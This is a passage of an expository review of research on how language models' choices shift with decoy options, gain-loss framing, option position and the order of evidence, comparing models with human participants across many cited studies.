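A larger, preregistered study found no attraction effect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asking it to respond as that person would. In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their twins each made three purchases. They chose between two products, then from a set with a decoy and from a set with an extreme option, in varying order. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, with descriptions written for the study so that they could not have been in the model's training data.

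| Effect on choosing the target (log-odds coefficient, standard error in brackets) | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (0.07) | −0.24 (0.14) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (0.07) | −0.54 (0.15) |

The people showed a significant attraction effect and the twins did not. The twins' 95% interval for attraction runs from about −0.51 to 0.03, so too few observations alone don't explain the missing effect. But the twins chose the target far more often than people did even before the third option was added, which is the same problem as with Flan-T5. When nearly everyone already chooses the target, a third option can barely raise its share but can easily lower it. The same applies to the negative compromise result. An extreme option that is good in its own right will take some choices from the middle one, and that alone violates neither regularity nor independence.

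Peng and colleagues interpret the result as excessive rationality, and suspect that models reproduce a human bias mainly when they recognise the experiment. Their evidence comes from questions with default options. In a famous organ-donation question with its original wording, 88% of twins stayed registered when registration was the default, compared with 61% of people. In a question about green energy with new company names, people showed a clear default effect but the twins showed no significant one. If decoys work the same way, models may have produced some of the earlier attraction effects by repeating examples from marketing textbooks. Nobody has checked this by giving the same model both a classic decoy problem and a disguised one. The twins were also imitating particular people, so their choices may differ from those the model would make for a user who asked for advice.

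The study's human participants showed no compromise effect overall, but those who spent longer on their answers did. Time made no detectable difference to the attraction effect. Since participants chose how long to take, the slower ones may have been more careful readers. Simonson's students showed nearly the opposite pattern when they expected to justify their choices, with a larger attraction effect and an unchanged compromise effect.

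### What a single extra option does to the odds

The most precise measurements come from Jev, a commercial decision model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. It doesn't write text or give reasons. Rajput and colleagues used it to classify customer messages and news stories, and set out their hypotheses before making 299,463 calls to the model.

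For each of 2,500 texts, they identified the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev was most likely to choose, B. They measured the odds of A against B with only those two labels listed, then again after adding a third. The third label was an off-topic label, a random label from the same set, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They tested every order of the labels, repeated the calls to estimate noise, and analysed the 647 texts on which both A and B had received at least 5%.

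The shifts are measured in nats, the unit of log-odds under the natural logarithm. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In the two main sets of texts, both of customer requests, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 nats after the correction for noise. A shift of 0.20 nats would turn an even split into 55 to 45, and 0.52 would turn it into 63 to 37. Random variation between identical calls was 0.15 to 0.17 nats.

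Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability moved the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. Labels similar to A or B moved them by 0.24 to 0.32 nats, and the paraphrase by 0.43 to 0.52. So Jev clearly violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the first set of customer requests, adding one label changed the top answer on only 5% to 6% of all texts, or 15% if the label was a paraphrase. Repeating an identical call changed it on 1%.

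These figures give the size of the shifts but not their direction. On average, a label similar to the wrong answer, placed last in the list, moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 nats. Rajput and colleagues had predicted that attraction would move the odds the other way, so they conclude that Jev shows a similarity effect instead. With a similarity effect, a label similar to the correct answer should have moved the odds away from the correct answer, but the average shift was 0.01 nats towards it.

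The results also depend on where the added label appears. When it came first, a label similar to B moved the odds towards A by 0.18 nats, and a label similar to A moved them the same way by 0.10. Taken alone, the shift from the label similar to A looks like attraction. The difference between the two shifts varies less with position, at 0.09 nats when the added label came last and 0.08 when it came first. Taking this difference removes the general pull towards the correct answer and leaves the similarity effect, which is real but small, multiplying the odds by about 1.1.

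The added labels were similar to existing labels but not dominated by them, so none of this tests the attraction effect in the usual sense. For example, a label for late payments may resemble a label for declined payments without being a worse version of it. Rajput and colleagues leave dominated decoys, compromise and regularity to future work.

### A paraphrase between two theories

The paraphrase is a version of the red-bus problem, and two classical theories make opposite predictions about it. Under Luce's rule, the new wording takes choices from every existing option in proportion to that option's share. Under elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the chooser picks a feature and discards every option without it, repeating until one option is left. Two wordings of the same label have the same features, so each step keeps both or discards both. The rival therefore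 keeps its share, and the two wordings split the original's share.

| Average probability | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.66 | 0.34 | |
| Luce's rule predicts | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev's answer | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase got only a third of the two wordings' combined probability instead of the predicted half. The odds of the correct label against the original wrong label rose by 0.37 nats, about halfway between the zero that Luce's rule predicts and the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts. For Jev, a paraphrase is a partial substitute for the original. This violates independence, but it is closer to the sensible traveller's choices than following Luce's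 rule exactly would have been.

The same may be true of accuracy. Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, which cut the shifts to less than 0.02 nats. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the list. The change of question may account for some of that loss, but Kev-4B, a model that scores every option separately, also did worse than Jev when there were many options. On contested texts, it was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options (75% against 73%) but less accurate with 255 (58% against 63% when the extra options were off-topic). Seeing the alternatives together seems to help a model choose between them, but it also makes the odds depend on the list.

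That dependence grows with the length of the list. With off-topic labels as padding, the typical shift in Jev's odds rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 1.02 with 255, and on average the long list moved the odds against the correct answer. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) found that each doubling of the list instead moved the odds towards the correct answer in Laya, a small open model that also returns probabilities without reasons. The shift per doubling was 0.24 to 2.07 nats, depending on the questions and the version of the model. A language model had written and labelled the texts they used. Both models therefore violate independence, but there is no general rule about which option gains.

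Models that generate text may be less stable than Jev. Rajput and colleagues read the label probabilities of Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model without instruction tuning, and found shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats when they added one option. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar instability in models answering survey questions. In its illustration, a model asked about the importance of family gives "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without the option "not at all important", which the model almost never chose, the figures become 75% and 15%, and the odds fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Adding that unpopular option back therefore raises "very important" from 75% to 84%, which would also violate regularity. But the answers form a scale, and removing its lowest point arguably changes what "not very important" means, so the merits of the remaining options may have changed.

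### Decoys and written reasoning

Some economists already model AI shoppers as unaffected by decoys. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) have their shopping agent pick the product with the highest true utility, whatever else is on sale. An agent that reasons before it buys might come close to this, but the decoy experiments can't show whether it does, because most of them didn't let the model reason before answering. Valkanova and Yordanov required a one-letter answer and did not try chain-of-thought. Itzhak and colleagues told Mistral's tuned model to give its choice with no explanation. The decoy test in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) also required a one-letter answer.

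Xie and colleagues come closest to showing whether writing a list of pros and cons makes a model's final choice more or less sensitive to a decoy. They asked GPT models for choices, suggestions, and lists of pros and cons, and found that all three depended on the other options present. This fits reason-based choice, but it does not show how writing the list affects the final choice, which would require comparing the same choices with and without the list.

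Studies that vary reasoning have left decoys out. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests six biases at different amounts of reasoning in 12,350 calls, but none of the six involves an added option. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how 20 reasoning and conversational models respond to the order and framing of gambles. These results may not carry over to decoys, since reasoning could weaken a framing effect and still strengthen a decoy effect.

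The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. It would place a decoy below x in half the prompts and below y in the other half, and ask the same model to answer either immediately or after reasoning. Both conditions would need every order of the options, because Buchanan and Foster found that chain-of-thought can enlarge or even reverse a model's position bias. They also found that chain-of-thought generally makes choices more decisive, so the comparison should use shifts in utility rather than raw choice shares. If reasons produce the decoy effect, the model should also choose x more often when its written reasoning cites x's superiority to the decoy than when it dismisses the decoy and compares x with y directly.

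## Gain and loss framing

A decoy changes the set of options. Framing keeps the options the same and changes only how the question describes them. The standard example is the disease problem of Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts, and people must choose between two programmes. One group read the gain wording and another read the loss wording:

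| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will die | 22% |

The risky programme saves 600 × 1/3 = 200 people on average, so the two programmes have the same expected value under either wording. Either choice is reasonable, but changing the wording moved the share choosing the sure programme by 50 percentage points. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave the problem to 234 students, the share fell from 72% to 32%.

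### How a description supplies a reason

The psychologists' own explanation is prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n:

- In the gain wording, the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme wins.
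- In the loss wording, the sure programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble wins.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, add that people give too much weight to sure outcomes, which would make the sure gain more attractive and the sure loss less attractive.

Reason-based choice predicts the same switch without assuming any curves. The gain wording gives a good reason to take the sure programme, that it saves 200 people for certain. The loss wording instead gives a reason to reject that programme, that 400 people will certainly die, and a reason to take the risky one, that nobody may die. All of these reasons are true under both wordings, but a reader who doesn't translate one wording into the other sees only the reasons in the version they were given. Calculating the expected values doesn't settle the choice either, because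 they are equal.

Some of the effect may arise because people sensibly fill in an incomplete sentence. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The psychologist David Mandel found that the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers.

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether giving reasons weakens framing effects. They used seven problems and 365 students, half of whom had to explain their choices. All seven problems produced framing effects, and explaining did not reliably reduce any of them. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the wording had a significant effect only on students who gave reasons, but with so many tests, that result could be due to chance.

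In a second study, 292 students saw both wordings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Among those who said they enjoyed thinking, 79% chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of the rest. Yet the wording they saw first influenced both groups equally. More thought seems to help people stay consistent once they notice that two questions are the same, but it doesn't lead them to reword a single question themselves. By analogy, a language model's chain-of-thought should reduce the framing effect mainly when the model restates the problem in the other wording or in neutral terms.

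### Conversational models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3's choices between gambles depended on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) describes three chatbots that each chose one disease programme when the outcomes were worded as gains and the other when they were worded as losses. The chatbots gave long explanations both times, so writing out reasons did not make their choices consistent. An updated version of one of them, Google's Bard, later gave consistent answers.

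Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test with four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each scenario put 600 units at risk (thousands of dollars, for the fund). The safe option always saved a third of them. The risky option saved all or none, with the chance of success given as either one in three or 10% to 50%. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

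In some runs the models could first open up to four of seven information cards about the options' costs, timing, reliability and so on. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap in percentage points with and without them:

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap without cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
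| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded shares.) All six models gambled more under the loss wording, as people do. The gap without cards also varied between paraphrases with the same numbers and the same frame, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. Results from only one wording could therefore be badly misleading about a model.

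The gaps may have been smaller with cards because the cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a push towards safety could raise its share only under the loss wording. That narrows the gap even if the extra information leaves the models just as sensitive to the frame. The cards also restated the outcomes in both wordings, which may have helped the models as seeing both versions helped the students. But GPT-4o-mini, which had the same cards available, ended with a slightly larger gap than before.

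### Recognising the experiment

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, so it is especially open to the objection that models show human biases mainly when they recognise the experiment. Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training data might have included the famous scenarios they tested, and *Machine Psychology* (2023) criticises studies that reuse such problems unchanged. A model that recognises the problem might show the bias because it imitates the original participants, or avoid it because it has learned that the two wordings are equivalent.

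Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the objection on gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model saw either the disease problem or an invented scenario with the same structure. Half the prompts said which psychological effect the study was about, and the other half presented an ordinary task. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the sure option under the gain wording:

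| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented scenario | 2 | 79 |

Without the label, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, but with it the model behaved much like the people in the original study. The effect was larger on the invented scenario (79 points) than on the disease problem (62), which rules out simple recall of the textbook percentages. There was only one scenario of each kind, so the difference may have little to do with novelty. The model may still have learned the general pattern that people show in framing experiments and reproduced it. When the prompt also told the model to be sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect reversed, to −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented scenario. This fits that explanation, because one sentence about personality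 should not reverse a stable dislike of losses.

Naming the experiment can therefore create a framing effect, but the effect can also occur without it. Chandramouli and Gernand never named their experiment, and all six of their models still showed large gaps between frames. Those models answered immediately, whereas gpt-oss-120B reasons first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also found reasoning models largely consistent across frames, so whether a model reasons before answering may matter more than whether it recognizes the experiment.

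The new topics don't fully answer the objection either, because the scenarios kept the number 600 and the option of saving a third for certain. Familiarity may also explain why, with cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option in only 73% and 66% of runs when the outbreak's safe option was described as 400 people dying, compared with at least 97% in every other scenario. That description is the closest to the textbook's loss wording, though the explicit mention of deaths could have had the same effect.

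### New scenarios, with and without thinking

A model is less likely to recognize a problem if its structure is changed as well as its topic. Kenneth Payne changed both in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, using three options instead of two. The first gave half a point for certain, the second gave one point with probability 0.5, and the third gave two points with probability 0.25, so each had an expected value of half a point. The points stood for things like market share, territory or a lead in a championship game, and each scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

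Payne gave these to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and collected 25 answers per model for each version. He scored the safe, middle and riskiest options 0, 1 and 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so a positive number means more risk-taking under losses. The safe shares below combine all the models:

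| Scenario | Safe choices, gain | Safe choices, loss | Effect, Claude without thinking | Effect, Claude with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | +1.80 | +1.68 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | +0.64 | +0.56 |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | +0.08 | −0.24 |
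| Career change | 42% | 87% | −0.56 | −0.60 |

The effect ranges across scenarios from almost the largest possible to a clear reversal, although the probabilities and payoffs never change. Payne concludes that the language of each scenario determines the models' attitude to risk. Models seem to respond to the story, but some of the stories also changed the facts. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and no option can recover more than two points. A coach who cares only about winning should play safe in the first case and has nothing to lose by gambling in the second. The career scenario has a similar problem. The person's industry is collapsing only in the loss version, and that is a good reason to take a guaranteed job.

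The border and naval scenarios are better evidence of framing. In both versions of each, another state has occupied disputed territory, and the main difference is whether the text describes the response as a defence against loss or an opportunity for gain. The models took more risk in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts, though they almost never chose the most aggressive option.

Thinking made little difference to Claude outside the merger scenario, and Payne found no systematic difference between the thinking models and the others. This is weaker evidence that reasoning has little effect than it seems, because the prompt asked every model for a rationale along with its decision, and in the published examples the rationale comes first. The comparison was therefore between shorter and longer reasoning, not between reasoning and none. With 25 answers per version, a moderate change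 could also have gone undetected.

The rationales suggest why more reasoning might not help. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time, found them equal, and still had to choose. Its remaining reasons then depended on the wording. In one answer it rejected negotiation because negotiating "concedes half the area permanently", and took the middle option. In another, apparently to a gain version, it favoured negotiation because of the "guaranteed territorial gain", though that gain was also half the area. Calculation may still help a little, since the models calculated less often in the military and sports scenarios, but across the experiment it had only a limited correlation with the size of the effect.

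In a final test, GPT-4o and o3 were given the options as bare mathematical symbols, with a starting point either below zero or at zero, and the framing effect vanished. The two models said they were indifferent in 98% and 100% of answers, and when they had to pick one option they always took the certain one. However, they were told that value rose linearly with points and were asked for the option with the highest expected value. A model could solve this without any preference of its own, so the result shows that the models can do the calculation, but not that they would be consistent if a real choice were presented without its story.

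### Wording that points to an answer

Researchers also use "framing" for wording that makes a wrong answer tempting. In the disease problem, neither programme is correct, and the only error is to switch between them when the wording changes. In a sum or a comparison of success rates, reasoning can lead to the right answer despite the wording. Evidence that reasoning helps with such questions therefore doesn't show that it would help with the disease problem.

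In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems about two people and asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts added a suggestive question or remark, such as "Person A often spends more". For each answer, they counted how often a model gave it when it was wrong. They report that including the word "more", "less" or "equal" in a prompt made models more likely to give the matching answer. Wrong "equal" answers were rare without a cue, but rose to as much as 94% with one.

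The evidence is less clear for "more" and "less". The sample remarks describe the first person, while the correct answer describes the second, so a hint that Person A spends less suggests that Person B spends more. Claude Sonnet 3.7 seems to have answered accordingly. With the remark at the end of the prompt, it wrongly answered "more" 58% of the time after a hint of "less", 25% after a hint of "more", and 46% after no hint. "Equal" means the same thing in both directions, so the errors it caused are better evidence that a word alone can sway an answer.

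Asking the models to reason step by step in prose brought most of the error rates below 30%. Reasoning helped less when the models had to use a fixed format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. Shafiei and colleagues read some of these fixed-format answers and found that the models had often done the arithmetic correctly but stated the result in the prompt's terms, for example saying that Person A spends less instead of saying that Person B spends more. In the prose condition, a second model extracted the final answer from the reasoning and could correct this mismatch, so part of the advantage of prose may come from the second model.

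Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, compared 45 models on eight biases. Their example of framing is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so choosing the second counts as biased. A score of 1 means that a model never gave the biased answer. The table compares conversational models with reasoning models of the same size and family. The R1 models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1:

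| Conversational model | Reasoning model | Framing score | Prospect-theory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 Qwen 32B | 0.60 to 0.87 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | R1 Qwen 14B | 0.37 to 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Llama 8B | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | R1 Llama 70B | 0.70 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

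Models with reasoning training had much better framing scores in four of the five comparisons, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had the best score, 0.94. The conversational GPT-4.1 also did well, scoring 0.81. The advantage of reasoning training makes sense for the surgeon question, where a model only has to convert 11% mortality into 89% success before comparing the two. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that when models gave high-stakes advice, switching a probability between gain and loss wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. A similar conversion, putting the probabilities into a standard form first, reduced the effect.

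The prospect-theory questions are closer to the disease problem because they involve gambles, and the reasoning models' advantage on them was mostly much smaller. But Knipper and colleagues count a model as biased if it takes 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average, and a consistently risk-averse model would do the same. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model follows expected value more closely, without being any more consistent between two descriptions of the same gamble.

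## Order of options and of evidence

Changing the order of options or evidence can change a language model's decision, even when the content stays the same. The term "order effect" covers three effects that need separate tests. A model may prefer an option because of its position, such as first in the list, or because of its label, such as the letter A. It may also give a piece of evidence more weight because of when it appears, which can change a verdict even when there are no options to choose between.

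### Position and label

Position and label are easy to confuse because option A usually comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of four positions in turn and found that some models avoided option D. Since D was also the last option, the test could not show whether they avoided the letter or the position. Separating the two requires changing the letters and the order independently, as *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) did.

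Where researchers have checked, an option's position seems to matter more than its label. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, found no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict. Most order effects in that study were small too, but GPT-5-mini was an exception, and the position it favoured depended on the answer format. It leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in an open answer, and towards the last-listed by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no.

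### How the favoured position depends on quality

The paint-colour experiment of Yin and colleagues was part of a larger study of when models favour which position. The models also picked the strongest job candidate, from résumés that GPT-4o-mini had written for four professions. In both tasks Yin and colleagues sorted the options into four tiers of quality and tested for order effects within each tier. When both options were good, the models tended to choose the first. When both were worse, they tended to choose the second, though the models switched at different points:

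| Model | Colours: tiers where the first option gained | Résumés: tiers where the first option gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Top two | Top one |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Top one | Top one |
| Llama 3 8B | Top three | Top two |

The switch seems to follow the model's preferences among the options. In English, GPT-4o-mini preferred blues to pastels, and it tended to choose the first option among blues and the later one among pastels. In Hebrew it preferred pastels, and both tendencies reversed.

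Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare options with a baseline learned in training, and so overrate good options and underrate poor ones. A chooser that takes the first option if it is acceptable, and otherwise takes the second, would produce the same pattern with two options. Neither idea explains the choices among three options. With randomness at its minimum, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the second-lowest tier, while Llama 3 8B, in the second-highest tier, chose the first and last colours equally often and never the middle one.

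Position usually affected choices more than the candidates' gender did. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, the candidate in the favoured position won 92.8% of the time, and 93.6% when both had the same gender. Names sometimes had a stronger influence than gender. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 comparisons, and such name preferences weakened the position effect when it chose among three résumés.

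### Ties and overridden preferences

Order effects do more harm when they make a model choose its less preferred option than when they only settle ties. To separate these cases, Yin and colleagues first ask for a choice in both orders with randomness at its minimum. If the model picks the same option both times, they call its preference robust. If it picks the same position both times, they ask again many times at a temperature of 1, using each order equally often. If the model then chooses one option in more than half the answers, they call its preference fragile, because order had overridden it. If the answers split evenly, the model is indifferent.

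They ran the second step on 12 pairs of colours, one for each combination of the three models and four tiers. Eight pairs showed a significant preference. Three of these had p-values below one in a million, which requires a split of about 75 to 25 with 100 answers per pair. The other four pairs may also involve a preference, since 100 answers would often miss one of 60 to 40. Order can therefore override real preferences, including some fairly strong ones.

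The experiment can't show how often order changes a model's choice, because Yin and colleagues deliberately kept pairs whose winner changed with the order. For the same reason, their finding that models chose the same position at least 98% of the time shows only that such pairs are easy to find among similar colours. Order may matter much less for a typical pair.

Buchanan and Foster give a better idea of the frequency. They showed seven open models pairs of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times:

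- When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 pairs.
- When the higher return came with a higher risk, it happened in 14% of pairs.
- When the two investments were equally good according to the model's estimated utilities, it happened in 42%.

So position mostly decides close choices, which fits the view in *Utility Engineering* that picking one position is a way to express indifference. That paper's main evidence is that utilities predict new choices better when researchers average each pair over both orders. But treating a choice that changes with the order as a 50–50 split should improve predictions for weak preferences as well as true ties, so this result can't distinguish the two.

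Pairs of identical portfolios provide better evidence for the indifference view. Across ordinary pairs, Gemma 4 31B leaned towards the second position by an average of 0.57 on the log-odds scale. A fixed bonus of that size would give the second of two equal options 64% of the choices, but when the two portfolios were identical, the model put nearly all its probability on one position. A rule for settling ties could explain this difference. Some order effects therefore look like tie-breaking, though the fragile preferences that Yin and colleagues found do not.

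### Reasoning before the choice

Reasoning could reduce these effects if it reveals a real difference between similar options, or increase them if the model starts with the option in the position it favours and then justifies choosing it. Buchanan and Foster tested this by telling four small conversational models to explain their reasoning before choosing an investment.

Their estimate of position bias, α, is the log-odds of choosing the first option, A, when the two options are equally good. The table also converts it to A's share of the choices. The last column divides the bias by decisiveness, to express it as the extra annual return that would have the same influence on the choice:

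| Model | α, direct answer | α, after reasoning | Share of A between equal options | Bias as extra return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 | 54% to 93% | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 | 59% to 82% | 3.9 to 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 | 67% to 89% | 2.9 to 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 | 58% to 24% | 1.0 to −1.9 |

Reasoning made the models more decisive, which alone would push A's share further from 50%. But the last column shows that the lean toward one position also grew relative to the effect of the options' merits in all four models, though in Qwen it changed direction. For Llama after reasoning, listing an option first had the same effect as adding 14.4 percentage points to its return, when the returns on offer ranged only from 2% to 18%.

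The Qwen result is the least convincing. On randomly drawn pairs of investments, Qwen already had a bias of about −0.99 without reasoning, so its change of sign may come more from the choice of pairs than from reasoning. The bias also varies with the options, so the shares in the table are approximate. Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates after reasoning. Still, the three increases are large, and nothing in the test suggests that reasoning removed the bias.

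Studies of reasoning models suggest the opposite. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' performance varied less with position than other models' did when answering questions from several documents, and reasoning models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* were largely insensitive to the order of gambles. The difference may come from training, since Buchanan and Foster only changed the prompt of small conversational models. It may also come from the task, since a question about documents has a correct answer that reasoning can find, whereas a choice between higher return and lower risk can be argued either way. But reasoning may not remove order effects even when there is a correct answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning in text did not reliably make answers to choice questions independent of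 order.

### Positions on a shop page

Larger models also show position effects in a more realistic setting, even when they write out their reasons. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and asked AI agents to buy one product for a typical person. They also instructed the agents to explain, before choosing, how each product performed on the agents' main criteria.

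From about 3,900 choices per model, they estimated how much each position was worth. If all eight products were identical, a shopper with no position bias would choose each 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply these shares instead:

| Model | Best position | Share | Worst position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
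| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Some preference for the top row may be sensible, since real shops often put the most relevant products there and the models were not told that the order was random. The column preferences are harder to explain this way, because the three models preferred different columns.

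The bias also appeared when the agents received the products as a text list, so it did not result from reading the page as an image. With the list, a product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times as high in the first position as in the last for Claude and 2.9 times as high for GPT-4.1, while Gemini favoured the third position. Telling the agents to ignore position on the web page did not significantly change the position effects in Claude or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced Gemini's preference for the top row. Adding that the user was price-sensitive weakened the top-row effect in Claude and GPT-4.1, probably because price then determined more of the choices. The agents were always asked for reasons, so these experiments show that position effects can persist when agents write out their reasoning, but not whether the reasoning weakened them.

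A model update can also change the favoured position. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Being in the top row reduced a product's odds of being chosen by about 7% in the preview version but raised them by about 80% in the official release. The lamp and the toilet paper that the model chose most often also changed, although the products on sale were the same. A correction for position bias fitted to one version could therefore make the next version's choices worse.

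### The order of evidence

The order of evidence can influence a judgment even when the answer scale stays fixed. A judge who hears evidence of a defendant's guilt before evidence of his innocence has the same information as one who hears it in the reverse order. In probability theory the order makes no difference, because P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B).

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with six simplified Polish criminal cases. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the incriminating and exonerating evidence in one order or the other, then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the trials they also gave a rating after the first part. Each model completed 720 trials, and the comparison came from an earlier study of 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys. The table gives the average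 final rating:

| Who judged | Intermediate rating | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to the evidence that came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Bessis and colleagues note that later statements in ordinary language often serve as updates or conclusions, so the models may have learned to treat them that way. The last evidence was also closest to the question in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its place in the argument from the effect of its distance to the question.

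Giving an intermediate rating increased the order effect in people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. It moved people's final ratings further towards whichever side the latest evidence supported. It raised GPT-4o's guilt ratings under both orders, but more when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-5.2's ratings changed mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

The experiment found that the advantage of the latest evidence grew when the models also gave a rating after the first part. Bessis and colleagues consider anchoring as one explanation, in which the first rating pulls the final one towards itself. But the first rating should be high after only incriminating evidence and low after only exonerating evidence, so anchoring would shrink the advantage of the latest evidence. The models may instead be treating the second part as a correction to the view they have just stated.

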